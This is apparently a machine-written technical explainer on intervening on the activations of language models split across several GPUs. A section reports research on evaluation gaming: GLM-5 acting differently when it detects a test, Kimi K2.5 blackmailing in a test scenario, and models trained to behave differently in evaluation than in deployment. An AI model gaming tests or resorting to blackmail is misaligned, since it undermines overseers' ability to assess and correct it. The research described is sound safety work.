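# Interpretability interventions on language models split across several GPUs

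## Editing activations, and how a model is split across GPUs

Interpretability researchers study how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. One of their main methods is the intervention, in which they change some of the numbers a language model computes partway through a run, let the run continue as usual, and compare the output with that of an unmodified run. If overwriting a single vector in the middle of the model changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", that vector carried much of the information that distinguishes the two answers. Researchers can also use interventions to steer a model, by shifting its internal state in a chosen direction while it generates text.

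Researchers developed most activation-editing tools on models that fit in the memory of one graphics processor (GPU). In that setup, every intermediate value is on one device, and a few lines of code can overwrite it. The largest open models need anywhere from two GPUs to several dozen, and engineers can split them in different ways. Depending on the split, the value a researcher wants to edit may be whole on a single GPU, divided into eighths across eight GPUs, or held as partial sums that mean little until the GPUs add them together.

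### What there is to edit in a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model gives each token a vector (768 numbers long in GPT-2 small, several thousand in large models). This vector, called the token's residual stream, is updated by a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each of these reads the residual stream and adds its output back to it. Attention moves information between tokens. It uses several attention heads in parallel, each combining values from the current token and earlier ones. The MLP processes each token separately. It multiplies the vector by one weight matrix to get a longer list of hidden values, passes these through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original width. After the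 last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction for the next token.

An activation is any vector or tensor (an array of numbers) that the model computes while processing an input, such as the residual stream after layer 7 or the hidden values of one MLP. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay the same.

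Each block's output is itself a sum. In the notation of *Weight Patching* (2026), an MLP neuron contributes its hidden activation times its row of the MLP's second matrix, and an attention head contributes its output times its part of the attention block's output matrix. Because each contribution can be computed without the others, engineers can split neurons and heads across GPUs and add up the results at the end.

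During text generation, the model writes one token at a time, and for each new token the attention heads need a key vector and a value vector from every earlier token. Software stores these vectors in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. An intervention on the prompt can therefore keep affecting the text long after it has run, because later tokens use keys and values that already reflect the edit.

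### Activation patching, step by step

In activation patching, the basic experiment, a researcher replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from a run on a different input. It needs two prompts that differ in one respect. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a widely used interpretability library, gives an example on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. The "clean" prompt is "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", and the sensible next word is "Mary". The "corrupted" prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", so the sensible next word becomes "John". Both prompts have the same number of tokens, so every position in one has a counterpart in the other.

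The measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". On the clean prompt it is 3.34, which makes "Mary" about 28 times as probable as "John". On the corrupted prompt it is −3.20. The experiment then takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen place, say the residual stream entering layer 5 at the second name, put in the stored clean vector. Every later computation proceeds from the replacement. Record the logit difference once more.

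Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise the outcome so that different prompts are comparable:

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. With the numbers above, a patched logit difference of 0.07 gives an effect of 0.5.

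Repeating the third run for every layer and position gives a map of where patching has an effect. In the TransformerLens example, which averages over eight such prompts, patching at the second name in the early layers restores nearly the whole difference. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the last token, from which the model predicts the next word. So the information about which name occurred twice is at the second name in the early layers, and something in layers 7 and 8 moves it to the last token. Patching attention outputs in these two layers has a large effect, while patching most MLPs has very little, which fits a task that mainly requires moving information between tokens.

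How far to trust such a map depends on how the prompt is corrupted and how the effect is measured. Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts about a landmark either by swapping in a different landmark or by adding random noise to the landmark's token vectors. In GPT-2 XL, the peak in the MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as with the swap. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur on ordinary text, and they recommend the swap. They also recommend measuring the logit difference rather than the probability of the right answer, partly because components that work against that answer can be missed when using probability.

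The direction of patching determines what it tests. The procedure above restores a behaviour, so it tests whether an activation is sufficient for that behaviour. Patching corrupted activations into a clean run breaks the behaviour, so it tests whether the activation is necessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an output that needs both component A and component B. Restoring only one of them has no effect, but corrupting either one breaks the output.

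The method is also slow. Each cell of the map requires one full run of the model, so 12 layers and 15 positions take 180 runs. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda proposes a shortcut that uses gradients to estimate all patches at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate is decent for small activations, such as the output of a single head, but poor for the residual stream. The shortcut also requires gradients to flow back through the model, which some ways of running a split model don't allow.

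### Hooks, static interventions and trainable interventions

Most researchers make these edits with hooks. A hook is a function that the software calls whenever a chosen module (a named part of the model, such as one layer or one MLP) runs. Most open models run in PyTorch, whose reference page *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook* explains that the hook receives the module, its input and its output, and that any value it returns replaces the output. Patching uses one hook to store a tensor in the clean run and another to return that tensor in the patched run.

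The hook receives whatever tensor the module handled in that process on that GPU. When the model runs on a single GPU, this is always the activation the researcher intended, but it may not be when the model is split across several GPUs.

Patching is a static intervention, meaning it has no parameters to train. Other static interventions overwrite an activation with zeros (zero ablation) or with its average over a dataset (mean ablation), or add a fixed vector to it. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) use vector addition to steer a tiny story-writing model with *pyvene*, a library for interventions. They add the vector for "happy" or "sad", scaled by 0.3, to the MLP output of every layer at each generated token.

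A trainable intervention has its own parameters, which gradient descent fits while the model's weights usually stay frozen. Wu and colleagues give the example of a module that learns the one direction in the residual stream after layer 8 that encodes a country's capital. As the model processes "The capital of Spain is", the module replaces only the component along its current direction with the matching component from a run on "The capital of Italy is". The loss is low if the model then answers "Rome", and gradient descent adjusts the direction to reduce the loss.

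The extra work can be worthwhile because an activation can contain information that the model doesn't use there. In a test on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, a linear classifier could tell the gender of a name from almost any activation with 100% accuracy, but the trained intervention found far fewer places where changing the activation changed the pronoun.

"Training-time intervention" can mean either fitting an intervention like this one on a frozen model or intervening while the model's own weights are being trained. In interchange intervention training, an example of the second, researchers patch activations during training and update the model until it has the causal structure they want. Fitting an intervention on a frozen model takes much less memory because only the small module's parameters need gradients and optimiser state, although the backward pass still has to run through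 every layer between the output and the intervention. Training the model itself requires them for every weight being updated.

### Whole layers on different GPUs

A network small enough to compute by hand shows what each way of splitting a model does to an activation. The network has two inputs, four hidden values and one output. For the input (1, 2), the hidden weights (1, 1), (−1, 1), (0, 1) and (2, 1) give hidden values of 3, 1, 2 and 4. The nonlinear function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, so it leaves these four unchanged. The output weights are 1, 2, 1 and 0.5, so the output is 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 9.

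The simplest split is layer placement, in which one process controls all the GPUs and puts whole layers on each. The software company Hugging Face offers this in its Transformers library through a setting called `device_map`. According to the *Transformers documentation*, the setting can assign layers to devices automatically, or users can write the map themselves, and an attribute of the loaded model lists where each layer went. Hugging Face's Accelerate library attaches its own hooks to the model, which move each layer's input to the right device before the layer runs, according to the *Accelerate documentation*. In the small network, GPU 0 could hold the hidden layer and GPU 1 the output layer. GPU 0 computes (3, 1, 2, 4), the software copies that vector to GPU 1, and GPU 1 computes 9.

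A researcher's hook receives the whole activation, just as on one GPU. The main extra step is putting any replacement tensor on the same device as the tensor it replaces. Hugging Face describes the feature as intended for inference, not training, and most of the computation runs with gradient tracking off, so it suits patching better than trainable interventions.

Pipeline parallelism also keeps layers whole, but runs each group of consecutive layers in its own process, usually with one process per GPU. Each process has a number, called its rank. Each process runs its layers and passes the result to the next. The GPUs work on different batches at the same time so that they all stay busy, as *SimpleFSDP* (2024) notes in its comparison of parallel methods.

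Here too a hook receives a whole activation, but only on the rank that holds the layer, and only for the batch passing through it. If a script tries to attach a hook to layer 30 on every rank, most ranks will have no layer 30 to attach it to. If an experiment copies a vector from an early layer into a late one, the script also has to send the vector between processes, because an ordinary hook does not.

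### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism splits each layer so that every GPU computes part of it. *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard scheme, to train models too large for a single GPU without writing a new compiler. The difficulty is the nonlinear function between the MLP's two matrices. Suppose each GPU took one of the two inputs, 1 and 2, and computed its share of every hidden value. For the hidden value with weights (−1, 1), GPU 0 would get −1 and GPU 1 would get 2. The correct result is ReLU(−1 + 2) = 1, but if each GPU applied ReLU to its own share first, the total would be 0 + 2 = 2. The GPUs would therefore have to stop and add their shares before every nonlinearity.

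Shoeybi and colleagues avoid that stop by cutting the first matrix by columns, so that each GPU computes some of the hidden values completely and applies the nonlinearity to them on its own. They cut the second matrix by rows, so that each GPU multiplies the hidden values it already has by the matching output weights. The GPUs communicate only after this, in an all-reduce, which sums their partial results and gives every GPU the sum. In the small network, GPU 0 computes the first two hidden values and GPU 1 computes the other two.

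| Quantity | GPU 0 | GPU 1 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | whole, one copy on each |
| Hidden weights | (1, 1), (−1, 1) | (0, 1), (2, 1) | sliced |
| Hidden values after ReLU | 3, 1 | 2, 4 | sliced |
| Output weights | 1, 2 | 1, 0.5 | sliced |
| Contribution to the output | 5 | 4 | partial sums |
| Output after the all-reduce | 9 | 9 | whole, one copy on each |

A hook on the hidden layer receives (3, 1) on one GPU and (2, 4) on the other. Each pair is correct but is only half of the vector. Anyone who wants the full vector, for instance to edit it, has to call an all-gather, which joins the slices from all the GPUs and gives every GPU the result. Both GPUs then have (3, 1, 2, 4).

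A partial sum is harder to notice than a slice, which is too short. The partial sum has the full width of the final output, so you can't tell from its shape that 5 should have been 9.

The software determines which of these a hook receives. In vLLM, an engine for serving models to many users at once, the column-cut layer leaves its output in slices by default. The row-cut layer normally performs the all-reduce before it returns, so a hook on its output receives 9 on both GPUs. If the all-reduce is turned off, the hook receives 5 on one GPU and 4 on the other. The row-cut layer also adds a constant, called a bias, to the output. With a bias of 1, the output should be 10. If both GPUs added the bias before the all-reduce, the sum would be 11, so vLLM adds it on rank 0 only. Similarly, if an intervention adds a vector on both GPUs before the all-reduce, the vector is counted twice.

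In the Transformers library, hooks exchange data between GPUs. Hugging Face's *Tensor parallelism* describes them as functions that run just before and after a module's computation and redistribute its input and output to the intended layout. The value a researcher's own hook receives therefore depends on the order in which the hooks run. PyTorch specifies that a hook registered for all modules runs before any hook on a particular module. On a row-cut layer, a global hook would therefore still receive a partial sum, while a hook attached to that layer after loading would receive the total.

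Attention is split by head, so each GPU computes the queries, keys and values for its own heads. As in the MLP, each GPU then multiplies its result by its own rows of the output matrix, and an all-reduce sums the products. To edit one head, a researcher has to work out which GPU holds it and its position there. For example, if a model's 32 heads are split across four GPUs, with heads and GPUs numbered from zero, head 10 is the third of the eight heads on GPU 1.

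The residual stream is easier to edit because each GPU has a complete copy of it after every block. Shoeybi and colleagues achieved this by repeating the additions and normalisations on every GPU instead of computing them once and sending the results round. An edit has to be identical on every GPU, or the copies will no longer match. Some configurations give up the complete copies to save memory. Megatron Core, documented in NVIDIA's *tensor_parallel package*, has a sequence-parallel option in which each GPU receives the summed result for only some of the tokens. A hook between blocks then receives full-width vectors for only those tokens.

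The final measurement may also have to account for the split. Shoeybi and colleagues also divide the vocabulary across GPUs, so the logits of "Mary" and "John" can be on different devices. Gathering all the logits for a batch would move tens of thousands of numbers per token, so in training they compute the loss from the split logits instead. A patching experiment needs only two logits at the last position, so fetching them requires little communication once the researcher knows which GPUs hold them.

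### Fully sharded data parallelism

Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) also splits the weights across GPUs, but only for storage. Each GPU permanently keeps a portion of every layer's weights, called a shard. Just before a layer runs, an all-gather rebuilds its complete weights on every GPU, and afterwards each GPU discards all but its own shard. The GPUs therefore exchange weights during the forward pass, instead of the activations they exchange under tensor parallelism. PyTorch's *torch.distributed.fsdp.fully_shard* (2024) shows that the current version also uses hooks, one to gather the weights before the forward computation and one to free them after it. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) points out that the GPUs still process different input data.

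In the small network, GPU 0 might process the input (1, 2) while GPU 1 processes (2, 1). Each GPU briefly holds all the weights. GPU 0 computes the hidden values (3, 1, 2, 4) and the output 9. GPU 1 computes the hidden values (3, 0, 1, 5), where the zero comes from ReLU, and the output 6.5. A hook on each GPU receives the whole activation, but only for that GPU's part of the batch.

A static edit that treats every example alike is nearly as easy to make in this setup as on a single GPU. Patching needs more care because the clean prompt and its corrupted partner may be on different GPUs, and averaging an effect over the whole batch requires the GPUs to exchange results at the end. Reading weights is harder than reading activations. Weight matrices are sharded outside the forward pass, and code that calls the model's `forward` method directly, instead of calling the model, skips the hook that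 gathers the weights unless the user has separately arranged for it to run.

### Combinations and expert parallelism

Large deployments mix these methods. vLLM's *Parallelism and Scaling* recommends tensor parallelism among the GPUs of one machine, where the links are fast, and pipeline parallelism between machines. With two machines of eight GPUs each, every layer is split across the eight GPUs of one machine, and a hook on the layer's MLP hidden values receives an eighth of them on each of those GPUs.

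Many of the largest models are mixture-of-experts models, which replace the single MLP in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and use a router to send each token to only a few of them. Expert parallelism splits these models further by putting different experts on different GPUs. If a whole expert is on one GPU, a hook on it receives complete vectors, but only for the tokens routed to that expert. The number of these tokens, and which ones they are, changes with the input. vLLM can also split each expert across GPUs with tensor parallelism while the attention blocks run on separate batches, so two hooks in the same layer can receive tensors that are divided differently.

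## What cannot be studied when the model must fit on one GPU

Many interpretability researchers avoid the complications of a split model by choosing one small enough for a single GPU. What they cannot study as a result depends on how large a model the GPU can hold and which behaviours appear only in larger models.

### Memory for the weights

A model's weights take up memory equal to the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. Most open models store each parameter in 16 bits (2 bytes), so the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB. NVIDIA's H100, a common GPU in research clusters, has 80 GB of memory, and the newer Blackwell Ultra has 288 GB.

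| Model | Parameters | Storage per parameter | Weights | H100s needed | Blackwell Ultras needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 2 bytes | 140 GB | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 2 bytes | 810 GB | 11 | 3 |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | about 2 bytes | 1,510 GB | 19 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | about 1 trillion | mostly 4 bits | about 600 GB | 8 | 3 |

The GLM-5 figures come from *GLM-5* (Willison, 2026), a short note on the Chinese company Z.ai's release of the model. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has more parameters than GLM-5 but needs less memory because Moonshot released most of its weights in 4-bit form. At 2 bytes per parameter, it would need 2,000 GB, or 25 H100s.

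GLM-5 is a mixture-of-experts model. It uses 40 billion parameters for any one token, according to *GLM-5* (2026), an introduction on Hugging Face. Using only some of its experts for each token reduces the computation but not the storage, because other tokens need other experts.

The GPU counts in the table are minimums. The KV cache and the activations also use memory, and H100s usually come in machines of eight, so in practice Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits takes two machines.

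### Why patching needs more than loading

A GPU that barely has room for the weights may still be too small or too slow for patching. The software must keep the clean run's activations until the patched run uses them, and methods that use gradients must also keep intermediate values for the backward pass. The number of runs required can be a bigger obstacle than either of these memory demands.

Some experiments look for the circuit behind a behaviour by patching edges, which are connections from one component's output to one input of a later component. Each attention head has three inputs, for its queries, keys and values. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (2025) lists 32,491 edges for GPT-2 Small and 810,703 for GPT-2 Large, and counts 85 million and 708 million parameters respectively. Patching every edge once therefore takes about 25 times as many runs on the larger model, and each run takes about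 eight times as much computation.

The same way of counting gives about 40 million edges for a model with 80 layers and 64 heads per layer, the shape of Llama 3.3 70B. At ten runs a second, testing them all on one pair of prompts would take 46 days. Attribution patching, the gradient shortcut, avoids most of these runs, but only if the setup can compute gradients. This kind of experiment therefore requires a setup that can load a 70-billion-parameter model and either run it fast or compute its gradients.

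### Which models researchers have studied

In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how far interpretability research lagged behind the best models. They recorded the largest open model in each of 184 papers from an existing survey of the field, and used its MMLU score to measure its capability. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge with four options per question, so guessing gives 25%. Where a model had no recorded score, they estimated one from its nearest neighbours.

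Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored under 40%, and a small share used models that scored 70% or more. Better open models were available by then, so Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering and infrastructure may be part of the reason. They had built a shared service for running experiments on large hosted models, which was meant to solve this problem.

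GPU memory can't explain most of the 60.6%, though. Meta released its 13-billion-parameter LLaMA in February 2023. It scored about 47% on MMLU, and its weights take 26 GB, so researchers with an 80 GB GPU could have studied it without splitting it. Some researchers will have had smaller GPUs, and others probably preferred a model like GPT-2 Small because earlier papers had already mapped parts of it. The one-GPU limit matters more for the gap between models with a few tens of billions of parameters and the largest open models.

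The tools of the time had the same limit. In January 2024 a pyvene developer opened an issue, *[P2] Multi-GPU model sharding with intervening evaluation and training*, noting that the library assumed the model would fit on one GPU and calling this "not ideal" for 70-billion-parameter models.

The survey is now dated, and later evidence is more piecemeal. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) report that earlier work on trained lenses, small modules that translate an activation into a prediction of the next token, stopped at 20 billion parameters. They use a 70-billion-parameter model. Researchers have also applied sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, to larger models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that by mid-2024 sparse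 autoencoders could extract features from models with billions of parameters. These examples show that researchers can now apply such methods to larger models, but they don't show how many researchers do so.

### Evaluation gaming in GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5

The clearest recent case for studying very large models comes from safety testing. Read and colleagues (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, studied evaluation awareness in open models, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. They also studied evaluation gaming, in which the model behaves differently because it recognises the test, usually better, which makes the test misleading.

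Read and colleagues found signs of gaming in GLM-5 and of test awareness in Kimi K2.5, but found neither in smaller models. One of their tests was Anthropic's blackmail scenario, in which a fictional company threatens the model's goals or continued operation and the model has an opportunity to blackmail someone. In about a quarter of its runs, Kimi K2.5 wrote that it might be in a test, but it was about as likely to resort to blackmail in those runs as in the others.

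Asking a model whether it is being tested is a poor way to study evaluation awareness. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that the question can itself alert the model to a test. The paper instead uses a linear probe, a simple classifier, to detect awareness from the activations, so it requires access to the model's internals.

The same institute later added steering vectors to GLM-5's activations to suppress its evaluation awareness. According to Smith's AI-written news summary, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, vectors unrelated to testing changed the blackmail rate about as much. One of them came from the difference between placing a book on the top shelf and on the bottom shelf. If that holds up, a change in behaviour after steering is weak evidence that evaluation awareness caused the original behaviour. GLM-5's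 weights take up 1.51 TB, so nobody could have run this check on a single GPU.

Smaller models also appear to react to tests. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered several open models towards and away from test awareness. Qwen3 carried out harmful tasks twice as often when steered away from it. The largest Qwen3 model at the time had 235 billion parameters, less than a third of GLM-5's total.

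Large models also differ a great deal from one another. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, in The Next Web, covers a 2026 study by Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, that used a version of the same Anthropic test. Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on the study's measure of evaluation awareness, and GLM 5.1 scored 39%. Training probably matters as well as size. Researchers who want to intervene on the behaviour found in GLM-5 have to study it in GLM-5 or in another model shown to have it.

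### Fitting a larger model by quantization

Quantization shrinks a model by rounding its weights so that each takes fewer bits. A weight can take 256 values at 8 bits and 16 at 4 bits. The software also stores a scale for each group of weights, which adds a little memory. Llama 3.3 70B takes about 70 GB at 8 bits, a tight fit on an H100, or 35 GB at 4 bits, which leaves room for activations. Llama 3.1 405B takes just over 200 GB at 4 bits and fits on a Blackwell Ultra. GLM-5 needs 372 GB at 4 bits, too much for either GPU. Even at 1 bit per weight, it would need 93 GB, more than an H100 has.

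Quantization's effect on speed depends on the experiment. When a model generates text for one user, the GPU spends most of its time reading weights from memory, so storing them in fewer bits can make generation faster. Patching usually processes many prompts at once, which takes more arithmetic per weight. If the software has to convert the weights back to 16 bits before multiplying, patching can be slower than on the original model.

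Rounding also changes the model under study. In the small network from the previous section, the last hidden value, 4, had an output weight of 0.5 and so contributed 2 to the output of 9. Rounding that weight to a whole number would make it 0 or 1 and change the output to 7 or 11. Real quantization uses much finer steps, but its errors carry over from layer to layer and patching often measures small differences, so a circuit found in a quantized copy may not exist in the original model.

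A researcher can test how much quantization affects a given experiment by doing most of the search on the quantized copy, then repeating the few most important patches on the 16-bit model with rented GPUs. If the effects agree, the search on the quantized copy was good enough. This is hardly a concern with Kimi K2.5, because the weights Moonshot released are already 4-bit.

### Offloading weights to CPU memory

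Offloading leaves the weights unchanged and keeps some of them in the computer's main memory, which is usually much larger than the GPU's. The software copies each offloaded layer to the GPU just before running it. Hugging Face's `device_map` can do this by assigning layers to the CPU. A hook still receives whole activations from the original model, so offloading avoids the main objection to quantization.

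Keeping part of a model in main memory makes each run slower. Suppose an H100 permanently holds 60 GB of Llama 3.3 70B and fetches the other 80 GB on every run. The link between main memory and the GPU carries at most about 64 GB a second, so the copying takes at least about 1.25 seconds. The GPU could read 80 GB from its own memory in about 0.024 seconds.

This makes text generation impractically slow, because the model needs a full run for every new token. A 1,000-token answer would take 21 minutes, and studies of evaluation gaming need many long answers. Patching on short prompts is slowed much less, because one run can process 100 copies of a prompt with a different patch in each, and the 1.25 seconds of copying is needed only once for all 100. Patching every attention head and MLP in the 80 layers takes 5,200 patches, or 52 runs, and the copying adds up to about a minute. Patching all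 40 million edges would still take nearly six days.

This approach is much more demanding with GLM-5. The computer would need about 1.5 TB of main memory, and a run that used all the experts would spend more than 20 seconds copying weights. Generating a single token can be faster because it needs only the experts the router selects, but a batch of varied prompts will use most of the experts.

### Studying a smaller model instead

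The simplest alternative is a smaller model with the ability or behaviour of interest. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues mention two that other researchers had used, Yi-34B and Qwen 2 72B. At 16 bits, Yi-34B takes 68 GB and fits on one H100, but Qwen 2 72B takes 144 GB and needs more than one. Both were weaker than Llama 3.1 405B, the leading open model at the time. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, has since judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model when it came out in June 2026.

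The same intervention can also affect smaller and larger models in a family differently. *TrustMI* (2026) steers how much an assistant trusts its users, in three pairs of smaller and larger models. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded at three steering strengths, where 0 means no steering.

| Model | Strength −2 | Strength 0 | Strength +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 1.1 | 14.3 | 9.3 |
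| Qwen 3.5 27B | 7.1 | 33.6 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.6 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.2 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 2.2 | 11.4 | 17.8 |

Negative steering made attacks less successful in all six models. A researcher with only the small ones would have found the direction of this effect but estimated its size poorly. Positive steering had less consistent effects. At +2, attacks on Qwen 3.5 9B succeeded clearly less often than without steering, while attacks on the 27-billion-parameter version succeeded slightly more often, although the uncertainty ranges for that increase overlap. Without steering, attacks succeeded at least twice as often on the larger model of each pair.

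Researchers can also train a smaller model, called a model organism, to have the behaviour they want to study. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* trained one to recognise evaluations and behave differently in them. Its training included documents describing it as using Python type hints (optional labels in code) during evaluation but not in deployment. Adding a steering vector then made it act as though it were deployed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compares its model organism with Qwen3.5-27B, whose weights take 54 GB at 16 bits. Because researchers know what they trained the model to do, they can check whether a method detects or removes it. However, a behaviour installed on purpose may work differently inside the model from one that emerged in GLM-5's ordinary training.

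Many questions don't need a large model. The mechanism that picks "Mary" over "John" is present in GPT-2 Small. A small model is also a sensible place to test a new patching method or find mistakes in the code. For some questions, the model's design matters more than its size. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared three types of circuit across six models. In models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share the same keys and values, the circuits were concentrated in one or two heads, and removing those heads broke them cleanly. In models of similar size where every head has its own keys and values, the circuits were more spread out and harder to disrupt. Six models is a small sample, but the result suggests that a small stand-in should have the same type of attention as the large model, not just the closest parameter count.

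## Whole layers on different GPUs: pyvene, TransformerLens and graphpatch

When a question needs a model too large for one GPU, placing whole layers on different GPUs is usually the easiest split to start with. Activations stay whole, so most single-GPU code still works. The code also has to track which GPU each tensor is on, because PyTorch can't combine tensors from different GPUs in one calculation.

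### pyvene's issue 54

On 15 January 2024, four days after pyvene's first release, the developer frankaging (2024), in *[P2] Multi-GPU model sharding with intervening evaluation and training*, listed what the library would need to support split models. Static interventions would have to attach to the right component on the right machine, and trainable interventions would need their parameters on the same machine as the component they edit. frankaging expected this to be a large task and proposed starting with static interventions at inference time.

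The releases since then have covered only a small part of this. Version 0.1.3 came out on 5 August 2024, according to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. In that version, Wu and colleagues made pyvene put the list of token positions on the same device as the activation it selects from. If the two are on different GPUs, the lookup fails before any edit takes place. They also fixed edits to single attention heads, which had worked only on GPT-2, and added the first code for running pyvene on NDIF, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' shared service for hosted models.

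No other entry in the release notes up to version 0.1.6 (November 2024) concerns multiple GPUs. The newest version listed on PyPI is 0.1.8 (May 2025). The library's design still favours a single device. Stanford NLP's *pyvene.models.intervenable base.IntervenableModel* describes a `set_device` method that takes one device for all the interventions and can also move the model there. With a split model, a researcher has to place the tensors by hand.

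### From a configuration to a hook

pyvene's users normally write a configuration, and the library turns it into hooks. Wu (2024), in *Introduction to pyvene*, defines the main fields. The component is the module to edit, such as `mlp_output` or `block_output`, and a layer number says which copy of it. The unit is the axis along which to select, usually token position, and the unit locations are the chosen places on that axis. In GPT-2, layer 8, `block_output` and location 3 select the residual stream after layer 8 at the word "Spain" in "The capital of Spain is", counting from 0. A further field can narrow the edit to a few of the vector's numbers.

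To replace this activation with the one from "The capital of Italy is", pyvene takes three steps:

1. It works out which PyTorch module `block_output` means in this type of model and attaches hooks to it. Users can also give the module's path themselves, for example `h[10].attn.attn_dropout.input`.
2. It runs the model on the source prompt, about Italy. A "getter" hook stores the activation at the chosen position.
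3. It runs the model on the base prompt, about Spain. A "setter" hook picks out the chosen position, computes the new value from the old one and the stored one, and writes it back.

Separate functions handle the last step's three operations. Stanford NLP's *pyvene.models.modeling_utils* lists them as `gather_neurons`, `do_intervention` and `scatter_neurons`.

The configuration has no field for a device, and pyvene doesn't need one to attach the hook. Under layer placement, a single process has every module object, so pyvene can find layer 50 whichever GPU holds its weights. This meets frankaging's first requirement. The remaining problem is that the tensors in step 3 may come from different GPUs.

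### A patch at layer 50 of 80

Suppose layer placement splits an 80-layer model evenly across four GPUs, with layers 0–19 on `cuda:0`, layers 20–39 on `cuda:1`, layers 40–59 on `cuda:2` and layers 60–79 on `cuda:3`. A hook on the output of layer 50 then receives an activation that is on `cuda:2`.

The source activation may be on a different device. If a getter hook captured it at layer 50 and didn't move it, it is also on `cuda:2` and the patch works. It is on the first GPU if it came from one of layers 0–19, or if the script saved it to disk and later loaded it onto the default GPU. A trainable intervention's parameters are on the device where the script created them, often `cuda:0`. A vector from `torch.zeros` is in CPU memory unless the script specifies another device.

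When the hook adds a vector on `cuda:0` to an activation on `cuda:2`, PyTorch raises a `RuntimeError` that begins "Expected all tensors to be on the same device" and names the two devices. In *GPU error on LoRA for token classification*, a user reports this error after adding LoRA modules (small trainable matrices) to a model. The same code had worked on a computer with one GPU. Another user with the same problem found that, without the LoRA modules, the code ran until it ran out of memory.

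The repair is to look up the activation's device when the hook runs and move the other tensor there:

```python
def add_vector(module, inputs, output):
    edited = output.clone()
    edited[:, position] += vector.to(edited.device)
    return edited

model.model.layers[50].register_forward_hook(add_vector)
```

The call to `.to` does nothing if the vector is already on the right GPU, so the same hook works on any layer and with any placement. (Some models' layers return a tuple, in which case the activation is its first element.) Moving the vector takes very little time because it is small. In Llama 3.3 70B it has 8,192 numbers, or 16 KB at 2 bytes each.

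Looking up the device is also safer than calculating it, because an automatic placement may not give each GPU exactly 20 layers. In a real model, the token embeddings and the final matrix take up memory too. The placement also depends on the setting: according to AMD's *Fine-tuning and inference using multiple GPUs*, `balanced` spreads the model evenly, while `sequential` fills the first GPU before using the next. A 140 GB model fits on two 80 GB GPUs, so on a machine with four of them, `sequential` could leave two unused and put layer 50 on the second GPU.

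An edit to many layers needs the vector on several GPUs. In pyvene's story-writing example, the "happy" vector comes from the model's embedding table and goes into every layer. With the four-GPU placement above and the embedding table on the first GPU, the first 20 layers would run normally and the error would appear at layer 20. It makes sense to copy the vector to each GPU once, before generation starts, rather than at each of the 60 layers on the other GPUs for every token.

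A researcher can move a trainable intervention's whole module to the GPU that holds its layer before creating the optimiser. The optimiser then keeps its state on the same GPU. Training also needs gradients to cross between GPUs.

### How Accelerate moves inputs, and why hook order matters

The Accelerate hooks that move the residual stream from the first GPU to the second, between layers 19 and 20, work differently from PyTorch's. Accelerate replaces a module's `forward` function, which does the module's computation, and keeps the original as `_old_forward`. The replacement moves the inputs to the GPU that holds the module's weights and then runs the original.

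PyTorch's own hooks run outside `forward`. As *PyTorch hooks Part 2* explains, calling a module first runs its pre-forward hooks, which can change the inputs. The order at each layer is therefore:

1. PyTorch's pre-forward hooks receive the inputs, still on the previous layer's GPU.
2. Accelerate moves the inputs to this layer's GPU.
3. The layer computes its output.
4. PyTorch's forward hooks receive the output, on this layer's GPU.

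The order matters at layers 20, 40 and 60, the first layers on their GPUs. Suppose a researcher uses a pre-forward hook to add a steering vector to the input of layer 40. The device map puts layer 40 on `cuda:2`, so the researcher puts the vector there. But the activation is still on `cuda:1`, where layer 39 produced it, and the addition fails. The same code works at layer 50, because layer 49 is on the same GPU, so a test there would not reveal the mistake. Moving the vector to the activation's device works at both layers.

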